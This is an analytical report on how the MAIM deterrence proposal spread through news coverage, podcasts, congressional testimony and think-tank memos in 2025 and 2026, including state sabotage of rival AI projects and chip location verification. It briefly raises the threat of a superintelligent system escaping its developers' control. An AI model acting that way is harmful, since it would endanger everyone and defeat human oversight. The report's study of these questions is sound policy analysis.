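# Mutual assured AI malfunction in policy discussion, 2025 and 2026

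## What the proposal says and what would count as its influence

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of deterrence between states that compete in artificial intelligence. According to the theory, a state that bids for dominance through AI must expect rivals to sabotage the project, and this expectation deters states from making the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) introduced the term in *Superintelligence Strategy* on 5 March 2025. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither nuclear power could attack first without being destroyed itself.

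Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, an AI data company, at the time. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced the work to non-specialists and directed them to two texts, a paper and a longer "expert version", which the authors revised in April 2025. Anyone tracing citations has to look for both texts.

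"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and proposes a three-part strategy for it. Deterrence, which includes MAIM, governs relations among the great powers. Nonproliferation means keeping AI chips, model weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. Competitiveness means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces, and securing the supply of chips that both would come to depend on. Many people in Washington already wanted nonproliferation and competitiveness measures before March 2025, and the paper's new ideas are mostly about deterrence.

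Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their strategy with three others. The hands-off strategy would free AI developers from testing requirements, sell chips to whoever can pay and let companies publish model weights. The authors do not consider this a security strategy, because it gives hostile states and terrorists the same tools. Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would stop development, either immediately or when a system shows some hazardous ability. The authors object that armed forces want those hazardous abilities and that no state could check whether its rivals had really stopped. The monopoly strategy is a government crash programme to reach superintelligence first, like the AI Manhattan Project that a US congressional commission called for in 2024. The authors' objection to it is MAIM, since rivals would notice the programme and would not wait for it to succeed.

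### The argument in four steps

Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this.

1. A state that reaches superintelligence alone endangers the others whether or not it controls what it has built. If it keeps control, it gains a strategic monopoly, meaning complete and lasting dominance over its rivals. If it loses control, the system itself endangers everybody, rivals included.
2. Large AI projects are hard to hide and hard to protect.
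3. Rivals that see such a project coming will therefore disable it before it is finished.
4. The state that was going to race knows this, and holds back.

Step 1 holds that a rival's superintelligence is intolerable whether or not engineers can control it. Much of the argument's reach comes from this, because a government can accept the conclusion without first settling whether control is possible. Step 2 is an engineering claim. A state could try to bury its datacentres, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would add years and enormous cost and still leave the project open to hackers and disloyal staff.

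Steps 1 to 3 alone lead only to sabotage. Step 4 adds deterrence, which requires the racing state to believe that its rivals can see the project, can reach it and would act. A writer who predicts that China would attack an American AI project is therefore making a claim only up to step 3, and may have no view on whether the threat of attack would make the United States hold back.

The authors describe the means of sabotage as an escalation ladder, which runs from espionage through covert interference and cyberattack up to physical strikes on datacentres. In a list of questions and answers, they deny advocating such attacks. They are predicting what states will do or threaten to do, and careful readers have understood them that way. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recasts the argument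 as three claims that lead to two conclusions. He presents its starting point as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival develops superintelligence alone.

### The description, the measures and the label

The paper contains a description of the world, a set of recommendations, and a phrase. People often adopt one without the others, which causes most of the confusion about the paper's influence.

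*Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the existing default. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers can already spy on and disrupt one another's AI projects, so any of them that raced for a monopoly would face the threat today, with no treaty or announcement needed. If that is true, it was true on 4 March 2025, before the paper was published. A general who has never heard of Hendrycks could reach the same view from an intelligence briefing, so a government can act on the description without citing the paper. If one state did break into another's AI laboratory, that would be evidence about whether the description is accurate, but it would not show that anybody in the attacking state had read the paper.

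The authors do not think the default looks after itself, and they recommend measures to keep it stable, several with Cold War precedents. Rivals should agree in advance which projects cross a line and what responses would follow, so that nobody escalates through a misreading. They should build large datacentres far from cities, so that a strike, if one ever came, would spare the population. They should open their projects to some transparency, up to and including inspection, so that each can tell a bid for superintelligence from a datacentre that serves ordinary customers. And they should refrain from hardening datacentres against attack. The reasoning behind this odd-sounding advice is that of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences: if one side can shield itself, the other side's threat stops working,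 and even a rumour of a shield may tempt somebody to strike early. (The advice concerns rival powers. Under nonproliferation the same authors want companies to guard model weights from terrorists.)

Some of these measures would be much stronger evidence of MAIM's influence than others if they appeared in somebody else's strategy. Remote datacentres and inspections would be weak evidence, because companies already build in remote areas where land is cheap, and inspection is a standard arms control proposal. But hardly anyone outside this line of argument would advise a government to deliberately leave its most valuable computing facilities exposed, so a text that did would very probably have been influenced by MAIM, even if it didn't use the name.

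The last of the three is the label, meaning the phrase and its acronym. It is the easiest to search for but the least informative about what its user believes. Even Hendrycks has used it in more than one sense. In March 2025, MAIM was chiefly the situation that states were already in. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published in September, says states would feel the impulse to sabotage regardless, and uses MAIM for the deterrence framework that stabilising measures could make out of that impulse. Both uses have a basis in the original paper, which describes a default and also a regime that needs maintenance. A writer who calls MAIM unavoidable and a writer who wants governments to build it can therefore both claim the paper's support, and a bare mention of the acronym does not show which view a writer holds.

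### Four grades of trace

Outsiders have to judge the paper's influence on government from texts, because nobody can directly observe how an idea reaches a government. A later text can be related to the paper in one of four ways.

A *citation* is a text that names MAIM, the paper, or its authors' deterrence argument. It proves that the writer knew of the idea, but not that the writer agreed with it, since critics also cite it, much less that the idea changed a decision.

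An *echo* is a text that uses reasoning distinctive of MAIM without naming it. A warning that a hostile state might attack American datacentres does not qualify, because security officials say such things about every kind of infrastructure and usually go on to ask for stronger defences, which is the reverse of what Hendrycks and colleagues advise. An echo must contain either the whole argument, in which sabotage leads to restraint, or one of the measures that make sense only if that argument is right. Even such a text may not show MAIM's influence, because the theory of nuclear deterrence is widely known and two people can apply it to AI without having read each other.

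A *parallel measure* is a policy that the paper recommends but that others had proposed independently. It does not show influence, even if its wording is close to the paper's.

A *departure* is a text whose stated aim or measures contradict MAIM's reasoning, such as a plan to win a lasting monopoly over rivals or to fortify datacentres so that no rival could interfere with the work inside. A departure shows that its writers did not base it on MAIM, but it may not show whether they had rejected the idea or had never come across it.

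A document can receive more than one grade. For example, a national strategy might share the paper's policy on chips and cite the paper in a footnote, but still pursue the monopoly that the paper's authors warn against.

### Chip location checks as a worked example

A recommendation can appear in the paper and then in a government document a few months later without the first having led to the second. Chip location checks are an example.

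In their chapter on nonproliferation, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI chips report their location and stop working outside an approved area, an arrangement known as geofencing. The paper came out in March 2025, and in May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the bill as requiring security mechanisms on high-performance AI chips before export, and lists periodic location verification as one possible mechanism. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for "location verification features on advanced AI compute" (Defense One, 2025). The timing makes it look as though the paper may have influenced both the bill and the plan.

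The paper's influence looks less likely when earlier proposals are considered. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January 2024, fourteen months before the paper. The CNAS report's central proposal was a hardened security module on every high-end datacentre chip, which would block the chip from running unless its software and any operating licence were up to date. CNAS considered enforcing export controls the most promising near-term use.

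Four months later, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, which CNAS dates to 6 May 2024, covered the location check in full. It compares the available methods and favours one based on delay. A server in a known place exchanges a cryptographically signed message with the chip and times the round trip. If the trip takes *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no farther away than *vt*/2. Signals in optical fibre cover roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after ten milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip look more distant, but making it look much nearer than it is would take a faster line than the verifier has allowed for. Brass and Aarne worry that private fibre, free of the usual congestion, could fool a system that expects ordinary internet speeds.

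They estimate that the method can locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres. This is much less precise than satellite positioning but often good enough to tell one country from another, as they show with real timing data in a case study of Japan and China. Satellite positioning has a more serious flaw for this purpose, because an attacker can fake a GPS signal for about $200. They estimate that the whole scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

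Location verification was already a familiar proposal by the end of 2024. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), dated 11 December, gives country-level location verification as an example of a mechanism the government could have implemented immediately. Its notes also record official interest in on-chip mechanisms. In October 2023 the Commerce Department asked for ideas for hardware that could limit the training of large models, with exemptions from export controls as the reward. In July 2024 Senate appropriators approved a bill directing the department to report on the feasibility of on-chip mechanisms for export control. Neither request was specifically about location checks, but both show that officials were already considering using the chip itself to enforce export rules. Hendrycks and colleagues cite RAND's 2024 work on on-chip mechanisms.

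The reasons given for location checks also match the older literature. IAPS and CNAS wanted them to catch smugglers, and Defense One describes the Action Plan's version as aimed at closing loopholes in export controls. Supporting location checks for these reasons doesn't require believing that states will sabotage one another's AI projects. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes them in its part on terrorists and pariah states, so they are a parallel measure that a reader could accept in full while rejecting MAIM.

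Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm campaigns for the Chip Security Act and cites the Action Plan's passage on location verification in its support. If the policy had an earlier origin, it could have come about without Hendrycks, but he and his colleagues may still have done a good deal to advance it. In that case, an advocacy group would have influenced a chip bill through arguments about smuggling, and MAIM would have played no part. The bill is also narrower than the paper's proposal. In its answers to the bill's critics, the Center for AI Safety quotes the text as requiring neither a kill switch nor geofencing.

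### Where a search can prove absence

The AI Action Plan is a finite document, so anyone can search all of it for "MAIM", "malfunction", "Hendrycks" and the paper's title. If none of these appears, the plan does not cite the idea, and further research will not change that.

The paper uses "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", while Hendrycks and Khoja use "Mutually Assured", so a search for the full phrase in one spelling misses the other. A case-insensitive search for the acronym, MAIM, returns the ordinary verb "maim" as well. Searches can also miss scanned pages and separate annexes. Because a search finds only words, somebody has to read the document and judge its reasoning to rule out an echo. "This text contains no echo" is therefore a weaker finding than "this text contains no citation", even for the same document.

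Nobody can list every newspaper article, podcast and think-tank publication, so finding no citation in them partly reflects how far the searcher looked. It is stronger evidence that no citation exists when the search covers more of the places where one would be likely, but it is never proof.

An author of Schmidt's standing can put an argument to officials in private, and no published document need reflect it. Influence on classified work is even harder to trace, because governments keep secret their ability to sabotage a foreign AI project, the point at which they would use it, and the intelligence that would prompt the decision. The offices with the most reason to think in MAIM's terms are therefore the least likely to publish, so the absence of public references does not show that military or intelligence planners have ignored the idea.

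Government secrecy also doesn't show that governments have adopted MAIM, since it is equally compatible with their having studied the proposal closely and with their having ignored it. Anyone who claims that the paper shaped hidden planning still needs evidence, such as a declassified memorandum or an account from an official who was present and remembers the paper changing a decision. Either would be better evidence than any number of citations.

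## Press and podcast coverage

Journalists who covered "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, in March 2025 could focus on a former chief executive of Google opposing an AI Manhattan Project, or on the paper's claim that rival powers would sabotage one another's AI projects and that fear of this might hold them all back. "Superintelligence Strategy" opposes a Manhattan Project mainly because of the risk of sabotage, so the two stories are connected, but a writer short of space could tell either one alone.

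The idea of a Manhattan Project for AI was already in the news. A congressional commission had proposed one four months earlier, and at the beginning of March the US energy secretary said the country was "at the start of a new Manhattan Project". Nolan's Fortune article of 6 March, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), is mostly about this idea and discusses MAIM near the end, largely in the authors' own words. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) also puts the warning in the headline and MAIM further down.

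The next morning, *The problem with a ‘Manhattan Project’ for AGI* (Nusca, 2025) carried a shortened version of Nolan's article in Fortune's daily newsletter. It keeps the warning, the commission, the Trump administration's $500 billion infrastructure announcement and an appeal for transparency and cooperation. It omits MAIM, deterrence and sabotage, leaving readers with only the general point that a race between superpowers could lead to conflict.

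Other writers gave sabotage at least as much room. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Suggests Countries Could Engage in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)* has the Manhattan Project in the line under the headline. DatacenterDynamics' *Former Google CEO suggests building data centers in remote locations*, written for the datacentre trade, leaves the Manhattan Project out and opens with foreign states blowing up training facilities. On the technology site Maginative, McKay, in *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, presents the paper as a plan for "deterrence through sabotage" and mentions the Manhattan Project once. A column in an Indian magazine, The Week's *The artificial general intelligence dilemma* (2025), covers both stories, as does an AI policy newsletter, Transformer's *Can we deter a race to superintelligence?*

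Hendrycks gave the podcast interviews. Two came out on launch day. The journalist Robert Wright titled his *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* and wrote an introduction explaining why he doubted the idea. The other was No Priors' *National Security Strategy and AI Evals on the Eve of Superintelligence* (2025). The Lawfare podcast followed on 20 March with *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), which has a full transcript. Big Technology Podcast advertised its 26 March episode, *AI's Rising Risks* (2025), as a conversation about virology, hacking and an international AI arms race rather than about the paper.

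### Ten pieces compared

The table covers the eight articles and newsletters, Wright's written introduction and the Lawfare transcript.

| Piece | Whose name is in the headline | Is MAIM named? | Main story | Stabilising measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan (Fortune) | Schmidt | Yes, near the end | Against a Manhattan Project | "Transparency", in general terms |
| Nusca (Fortune newsletter) | Nobody | No | Against a Manhattan Project | "Transparency", in general terms |
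| Semafor | Nobody ("Tech leaders") | Yes | Against a Manhattan Project | None |
| Gizmodo | Schmidt | In the headline only | Both | None |
| The Week | Nobody | Yes | Both | None |
| Transformer | Nobody | Yes | Both | Clearer escalation ladder, definition of a destabilising project, verification |
| Frazier and colleagues (Lawfare) | Hendrycks | Yes | Both | Datacentres away from cities, mutual inspection, no state-proof security |
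| DatacenterDynamics | Schmidt ("Former Google CEO") | Yes | Sabotage | Remote sites, transparency, inspections |
| McKay (Maginative) | Nobody | Yes, also in the headline | Sabotage | None |
| Wright (Nonzero) | Hendrycks | Yes, also in the headline | Sabotage | Mentioned, none specified |

In the ten pieces, the Manhattan Project warning reached no further than the deterrence scheme, although the warning is simpler and was already topical. Three pieces lead with the warning, three lead with sabotage, and four give both. Nine name MAIM, while seven carry the warning, or eight counting McKay's passing mention. Four quote the definition of MAIM, in which a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals", and four quote the line that a Manhattan Project assumes rivals will accept "an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everybody).

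The ten pieces are a small, non-random sample. Including podcasts and specialist newsletters favours MAIM, because they have room for an unfamiliar acronym. All five pieces for a general readership (two from Fortune and one each from Gizmodo, Semafor and The Week) include the warning, and four name MAIM, one of them only in its headline. The hypothesis may still partly hold for mass-market news, but a difference of one article is weak evidence. The count also doesn't measure how many people read each piece.

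The names show a clearer pattern. Hendrycks comes first on the paper's title page, yet his name is in no headline except those of his own interviews, and Wang's is in none at all. Semafor describes the authors as Schmidt and "two AI industry bosses", although Hendrycks runs a nonprofit. Gizmodo leaves him out entirely and calls the work "the Schmidt and Wang paper", which makes it easier to suspect a sales pitch. Schmidt had a drone company, as Gizmodo points out, and Wang's Scale AI had signed a contract that week to supply the Pentagon with AI agents for military planning. (Hendrycks was no complete outsider to the industry either. No Priors introduced him as an adviser to Scale AI and to Elon Musk's company xAI.)

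### What the coverage left out

Several writers presented MAIM as advice rather than a forecast. According to Gizmodo, the United States should work on cyberattacks and similar methods for disabling threatening AI projects. A columnist in The Week described MAIM as a recommendation that governments "proactively disable" such projects abroad, and objected that soldiers prefer attack to defence and that states will disagree about what counts as threatening. These are reasonable objections to a plan to attack first, but they barely address the restraint that the threat of attack is supposed to produce.

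Hendrycks and his co-authors deny advocating attacks, but the journalists had some basis for saying they did. In the Lawfare interview, Hendrycks said it would make sense for the United States to get better at spying on foreign AI programmes and to develop cyberattacks against datacentres and the power plants that supply them. He argued that a believable threat of this kind would keep anyone from having to resort to missiles. A hurried reader could easily miss that he wants the government to have these weapons as a deterrent.

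The measures meant to keep deterrence stable received less coverage than anything else in the paper, and only three of the ten pieces describe any of them specifically. One is from DatacenterDynamics, which had an obvious reason to cover them because its readers decide where datacentres go. The most detailed account is in the Lawfare interview, where Frazier asked why anyone would want datacentres outside cities. Hendrycks answered by citing city avoidance, the nuclear planners' idea of aiming at the other side's military bases and not its population. He explained that a saboteur can stop an AI project by disabling the power plant next to it, and that the attack is far more provocative if the plant also supplies a city.

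Hendrycks had to clarify the advice against hardening datacentres in his conversation with Frazier. He had remarked that a single unknown flaw in Slack, the workplace messaging service, would let Chinese spies read the internal discussions of the leading American AI companies. Frazier replied that he hoped somebody had told the White House that the companies needed to protect their Slack. Hendrycks objected that security good enough to keep out a superpower would take years, make the companies lose much of their workforce and make relations between the powers less stable. He preferred the precedent of the Open Skies Treaty, under which states let one another's surveillance aircraft fly over their territory.

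No other piece in the set contains this advice, although it would be the clearest sign of MAIM's influence on somebody else's strategy. An official who knew MAIM only from the news would probably have known about the name and the threat of sabotage, but not this advice.

### Doubts about the deterrence step

Two writers who explained the deterrence argument at length did not believe it would work. According to Transformer, mutual assured destruction works, so far as it does, because a state under nuclear attack knows that it will be destroyed, can see the missiles coming, and can be sure that it can retaliate. With superintelligence, China might doubt that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, would have no clear sign that the United States was close to succeeding, and could not be sure that its sabotage would work. If the sabotage failed, China would face a superintelligent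 rival that knew who had attacked it.

Transformer predicts a worse result than the nuclear standoff. China would constantly carry out low-level sabotage, because cyberattacks are cheap and it could never be certain that the United States wasn't racing. The United States would race anyway, guessing that China would not dare do anything bigger.

Wright doubts that governments can tell when they are frightening each other. He suspects that China finds the American restrictions on chip exports, which all three authors support, more threatening than Washington realises. The most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan. While China could buy those chips, it had a reason not to start a war that would wreck the factories, and the restrictions have weakened that reason. Wright argues that, by the paper's own logic, a growing American lead would give China a reason to put the factories out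 of action. He concludes that Washington and Beijing urgently need to negotiate rules for AI.

Both writers take the danger of sabotage seriously but reject the argument that it leads to restraint. Semafor also reports doubts from researchers at RAND, who questioned whether sabotage would work at all because they thought cloud computing would leave no central site to knock out.

### The alarm of September 2026

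Eighteen months later, AI danger was front-page news. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning about extinction, and on 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed the idea of new guardrails. Commentators who had a theory of deterrence between AI powers in mind had a good opportunity to bring it up.

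A 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, cites the paper. It contrasts the administration's embrace of the Manhattan Project as a model with the conclusion of Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage, including attacks on datacentres. Schmidt is again named first, and is introduced by his ten years at the head of Google. The passage does not use the term MAIM. It reports the prediction that racing would destabilise the world, and treats this as the same conclusion that the physicist Max Tegmark reached when he called an AGI race "a suicide race". The summary is fairly faithful, but it omits the stabilising measures and any suggestion that mutual threats might keep the peace.

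In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, published the same month, the Bloomberg columnist Andreas Kluth looks for Cold War ideas that fit the AI race. He tries Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life; the strategist Thomas Schelling's two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol; and President Kennedy's sword of Damocles. He does not mention MAIM, the paper or its authors.

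Kluth's column doesn't echo MAIM either. He fears losing control of the machines, and sabotage plays no part in his reasoning. He credits deterrence with stabilising the Cold War but argues that AI has no such stability, so he wants both countries to slow down together and verify that the other has done so. One columnist's silence is weak evidence, but a reference to MAIM would have fitted well in a column about nuclear analogies for AI. Evidently, MAIM had not become an analogy that a writer on this subject felt obliged to address.

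Hong Kong's The Standard published an editorial, *Guardrails for the machine age*, before that month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. It starts from the premise, which Hendrycks and his co-authors share, that no nation could survive an out-of-control superintelligence. The editorial calls for a binding agreement modeled on Cold War treaties, with joint early warning and outside safety audits, but does not discuss deterrence by sabotage.

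The Common Dreams piece is the latest press citation found as of the first week of October 2026. A podcast episode from that month, Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, may contain another. In it, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote a government-commissioned report on AI risk in 2024, discuss how the United States might enforce a slowdown agreement with China. One segment, under four minutes long, is called "Offensive Operations and Deterrence". The title isn't enough to establish that the segment covers mutual assured AI malfunction, since people talked about deterrence long before the concept appeared in March 2025.

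### Reports of the reception in Washington

Officials could have read about MAIM by name in this coverage, but it does not establish whether they took up the idea, and the journalists could only guess. Gizmodo wrote that Schmidt's warnings were unlikely to have much effect on a president who wanted American dominance in AI. Transformer described the paper as notable partly because Schmidt and Wang were China hawks with influence in Washington. McKay left open whether MAIM would become formal doctrine.

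The most direct report comes from Hendrycks, who is not a neutral source. He told Frazier in mid-March that he had been in Washington the week before to talk about the paper, including in the Eisenhower building, where many of the president's staff have their offices. He said that national security people interested in AI had received it well, while others still thought AI was hype, and Congress was generally further behind. He wanted the idea to be well understood and "lying around" when some advance in AI made the question urgent. He also said he was describing where the world might be later, and that he didn't think China had MAIM on its radar yet. This is more modest than the paper's claim, quoted in Transformer, that MAIM "already describes" the position of the AI superpowers.

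Judging by his account, some people in the White House probably heard the argument from its lead author within a couple of weeks of publication. He did not name them or mention any decision they changed, and none of the ten pieces quotes a serving official's reaction to the paper.

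## Eric Schmidt's name and the endorsements

Hendrycks did most of the public explaining of MAIM, but Schmidt was the author already known in Washington. He had run Google, and from 2018 to 2021 he led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body created by Congress. After it closed, he continued its work through a nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*, describes him as SCSP's co-founder, chair and major funder. SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, had been chief of staff to one of President Trump's first-term national security advisers. According to AI Today (2025), SCSP was modeled on a 1950s project in which Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, gathered experts to write reports on American policy.

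The commission's record gives some idea of how much Schmidt could influence government. Congress wrote some of its recommendations into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, including a steering committee on emerging technology at the Pentagon. Schmidt also says that while on the commission he worked with the Trump and Biden administrations on restricting China's access to chips, which the executive branch did by regulation. Other proposals were not adopted. In 2021 the commission recommended a central body to coordinate technology policy, which Schmidt wanted in the White House under the vice president. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he complained that it still did not exist. So Schmidt got only part of what he asked for even with a mandate from Congress, which "Superintelligence Strategy" did not have.

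Schmidt had wanted a theory of deterrence for AI well before 2025. At the Aspen Security Forum in 2022, he said that the United States and China might need a "deterrence treaty", according to AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*. He cited an early Cold War rule against surprise nuclear tests as a precedent. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, quotes him as saying that "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward". MAIM is such a theory, although it depends on threats rather than the kind of agreement he suggested at Aspen.

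### What he said after March 2025

On 9 April 2025, five weeks after the paper came out, Schmidt testified before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to the committee's official transcript, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he said superintelligence could arrive within a decade and added, "It is crucial that America get there first." He said this worried him much more than Taiwan did, because a China with superintelligence would change the balance of power in ways nobody could predict or handle. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) reported the testimony as a call to win the race to superintelligence.

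Neither Schmidt's opening statement nor his eight pages of written testimony mentions MAIM or the paper. In writing, he told the committee that "We are in a race, and we must win". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's warning against any state's bid to reach superintelligence alone. The two positions are partly compatible, because a Chinese monopoly is also intolerable under MAIM, and the paper calls for the United States to compete hard in chips and drones. But the paper applies the same reasoning to China, which could not accept an American superintelligence and would act against it. Schmidt's prepared remarks gave the committee only the American side of this argument.

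The written testimony comes closest to MAIM in a sentence about China. It lists theft of intellectual property, the "modification of systems", a Chinese monopoly and "preparatory attacks" as risks, and several of these resemble rungs on the paper's escalation ladder. The testimony presents them as threats to defend against and recommends "hardened" cybersecurity in the energy sector. It also says that Washington and Beijing need channels of communication to avoid accidental escalation. That is consistent with the paper, but most people who write about the two countries would also agree with it.

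In the same week, Schmidt gave an interview at the TED conference. In Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, he casts himself as the villain, six months behind a rival who is about to reach superintelligence. He argues that the follower will never catch up, because the leader's AI programmers are improving the leader's AI and the lead grows faster as the leader nears superintelligence. The villain tries to steal the code, then to send in spies, and then to tamper with the rival's model so that he can get ahead. The leader has protected against the theft and the spies, and the tampering fails too, so the villain's next choice is to bomb the datacentre.

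This scenario presents steps 1 to 3 of the MAIM argument well, from Beijing's side. It also illustrates the paper's least intuitive advice, which is not to harden datacentres against rival powers. The villain resorts to bombs only because the leader's security has defeated everything milder. Schmidt did not draw that lesson, or say that the leader might hold back if it foresaw the bombs. He said that people were already discussing preemption and that "We don't have any language in our society" for the problem, although a paper he had put his name to the month before offered such language.

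He repeated the scenario in June at SCSP's AI+ Expo, a large Washington fair for defence officials and technology companies. Goldman connects it to a proposed doctrine, "Mutual AI Malfunction", that would slow both sides down. Of the accounts of Schmidt's later talks, hers is closest to the full argument because it includes restraint. But she wrongly traces the doctrine to *The Age of AI*, the 2021 book Schmidt wrote with Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher. The term dates from March 2025, and she leaves out Hendrycks and Wang as a result.

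The shortened name appears again in July in *Moonshots EP 183* (2025), a summary of Schmidt's appearance on the Moonshots podcast. The summary lists a "Mutual AI Malfunction deterrence framework" among the topics, beside Kissinger's realism and chip tracking. (A search for either spelling of the full name would miss this phrase because it omits "Assured".) It also lists "plutonium-level data center security" and a future with ten nationalised super-models. Such security makes sense against terrorists, but if it could also keep out the Chinese state, it would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

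By August 2025 Schmidt was faulting the United States for concentrating on artificial general intelligence (AGI) while China puts ordinary AI to use throughout its society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes opinion pieces making this criticism by him and by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. CSET agrees that the focus on AGI is distracting American companies from practical applications, but objects that China is still pursuing AGI. Schmidt's new position makes MAIM less urgent without refuting it, since a government that took the advice would put less effort into the race MAIM is supposed to restrain and have less reason to consider sabotage.

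The next May he spoke at another SCSP event, and the transcript, *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2026), shows him passing up several chances to bring up MAIM. He estimated that China was about six months behind, the same gap as in his 2025 scenario, but did not mention the scenario. The moderator recalled the Cold War missile gap and asked what would happen to deterrence and stability if neither side could count the other's AI. The MAIM proposal addresses this problem through espionage and mutual inspection, but Schmidt talked about robots, simulation and the battlefield data that the American military needs.

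Later in the conversation he turned to relations between the powers. He wondered whether all the parties could meet and agree on limits, but said the deal might fail because a country that had built something clearly better would be tempted to break it and take the advantage. He compared this to OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. He thought countries still lacked a common language or rules for the problem, and he welcomed the Trump administration's interest in working on it. He did not mention the threat of sabotage, which is MAIM's answer to this problem.

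Schmidt repeated the sabotage story through the middle of 2025, usually without the step about restraint, but did not use it in this conversation, ten months after the podcast. That is some evidence that he lost interest, though one event cannot establish that he dropped MAIM for good, and he retracted nothing in any of these statements. His concern about proliferation persisted. In January 2025, as Nolan notes, he had urged American investment in open-source AI in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in his April testimony he called Western leadership in open source vital. At TED he was already worried about an open model reaching the next Osama bin Laden. In May 2026, his answer on world order dealt much more with this danger than with any standoff between governments.

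In the same talk, Schmidt says that companies are putting datacentres in remote places with their own power plants because the public grid can't handle the demand. The paper recommends roughly the same thing, but to spare cities, so these locations alone aren't evidence of its influence.

### What SCSP recommended

Two months before the paper argued against an AI Manhattan Project, Schmidt's organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposed several. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a six-page memo to the president, calls for parallel "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. SCSP also published it as a *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. The memo argues that AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend purely on hardware, so the government could afford to run several programmes and improve its chances. A steering committee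 reporting to the president would start them within six months. One programme would put a large AGI computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge.

The memo's stated goal is American "domination", and it ends by promising to "secure dominance for the next century". This is the monopoly strategy that the paper rejects. SCSP foresees attempts to sabotage American AGI, but it proposes mandatory cybersecurity standards in response rather than restraint. The location also conflicts with the paper, which recommends building large datacentres far from cities.

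Some of SCSP's other recommendations look more like the paper's. Both recommend export controls, protection for model weights and a counter-proliferation effort. SCSP also asks the National Security Council to prepare options for the president to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" foreign AGI systems. These options resemble MAIM, but they are for use against systems already "weaponized against the United States", such as platforms for biological weapons or autonomous cyberattack, while MAIM's sabotage would come before a project is finished. With the security standards also in place, Washington could disable other countries' systems while keeping its own safe, so the threat would not be mutual.

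The two documents therefore conflict, and completely on the main question. The memo is a departure in the terms used for later texts, although SCSP cannot have been rejecting a paper that did not exist yet. The memo came first, so if a later government document asks for ways to disrupt hostile AI, the idea could have come from the memo or its readers. Such a request is therefore at most a parallel measure.

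The memo was consistent with an SCSP plan of May 2024 that had "Strategic Victory" in its subtitle. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the plan and compares it with *Situational Awareness*, an essay published a month later in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted and defended a government-led American push to superintelligence. The post concludes that fairly mainstream discussion in Washington was already moving that way.

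Schmidt chairs SCSP, yet he signed a paper that differs from its memo on whether to race. He may have changed his mind over the winter, or he may have left the memo to his staff, whose work need not match everything he signs. His April testimony to Congress does not fit well with a change of mind, because on whether to race it is closer to the memo than to the paper. In it, he says he continues the commission's work through SCSP, repeats SCSP's call to make fusion power a national priority, and closes with a section on "Securing American Dominance".

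### Hendrycks and Wang

Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, is the author who kept working on MAIM, first in interviews and then in the September 2025 reply to critics that he wrote with Khoja. He gave more specific reasons than Schmidt for publishing when they did. He told Frazier and colleagues that "reasoning" models were quickly getting better at software and science, so AI might become a much bigger political issue by the middle of 2025. He also thought the American lead over China had shrunk too far for the United States to rely on a Manhattan Project. He expected more and more decision makers to join what Schmidt calls the "San Francisco school", which predicts very powerful AI within the decade, and then to see for themselves why no power could let another get superintelligence first.

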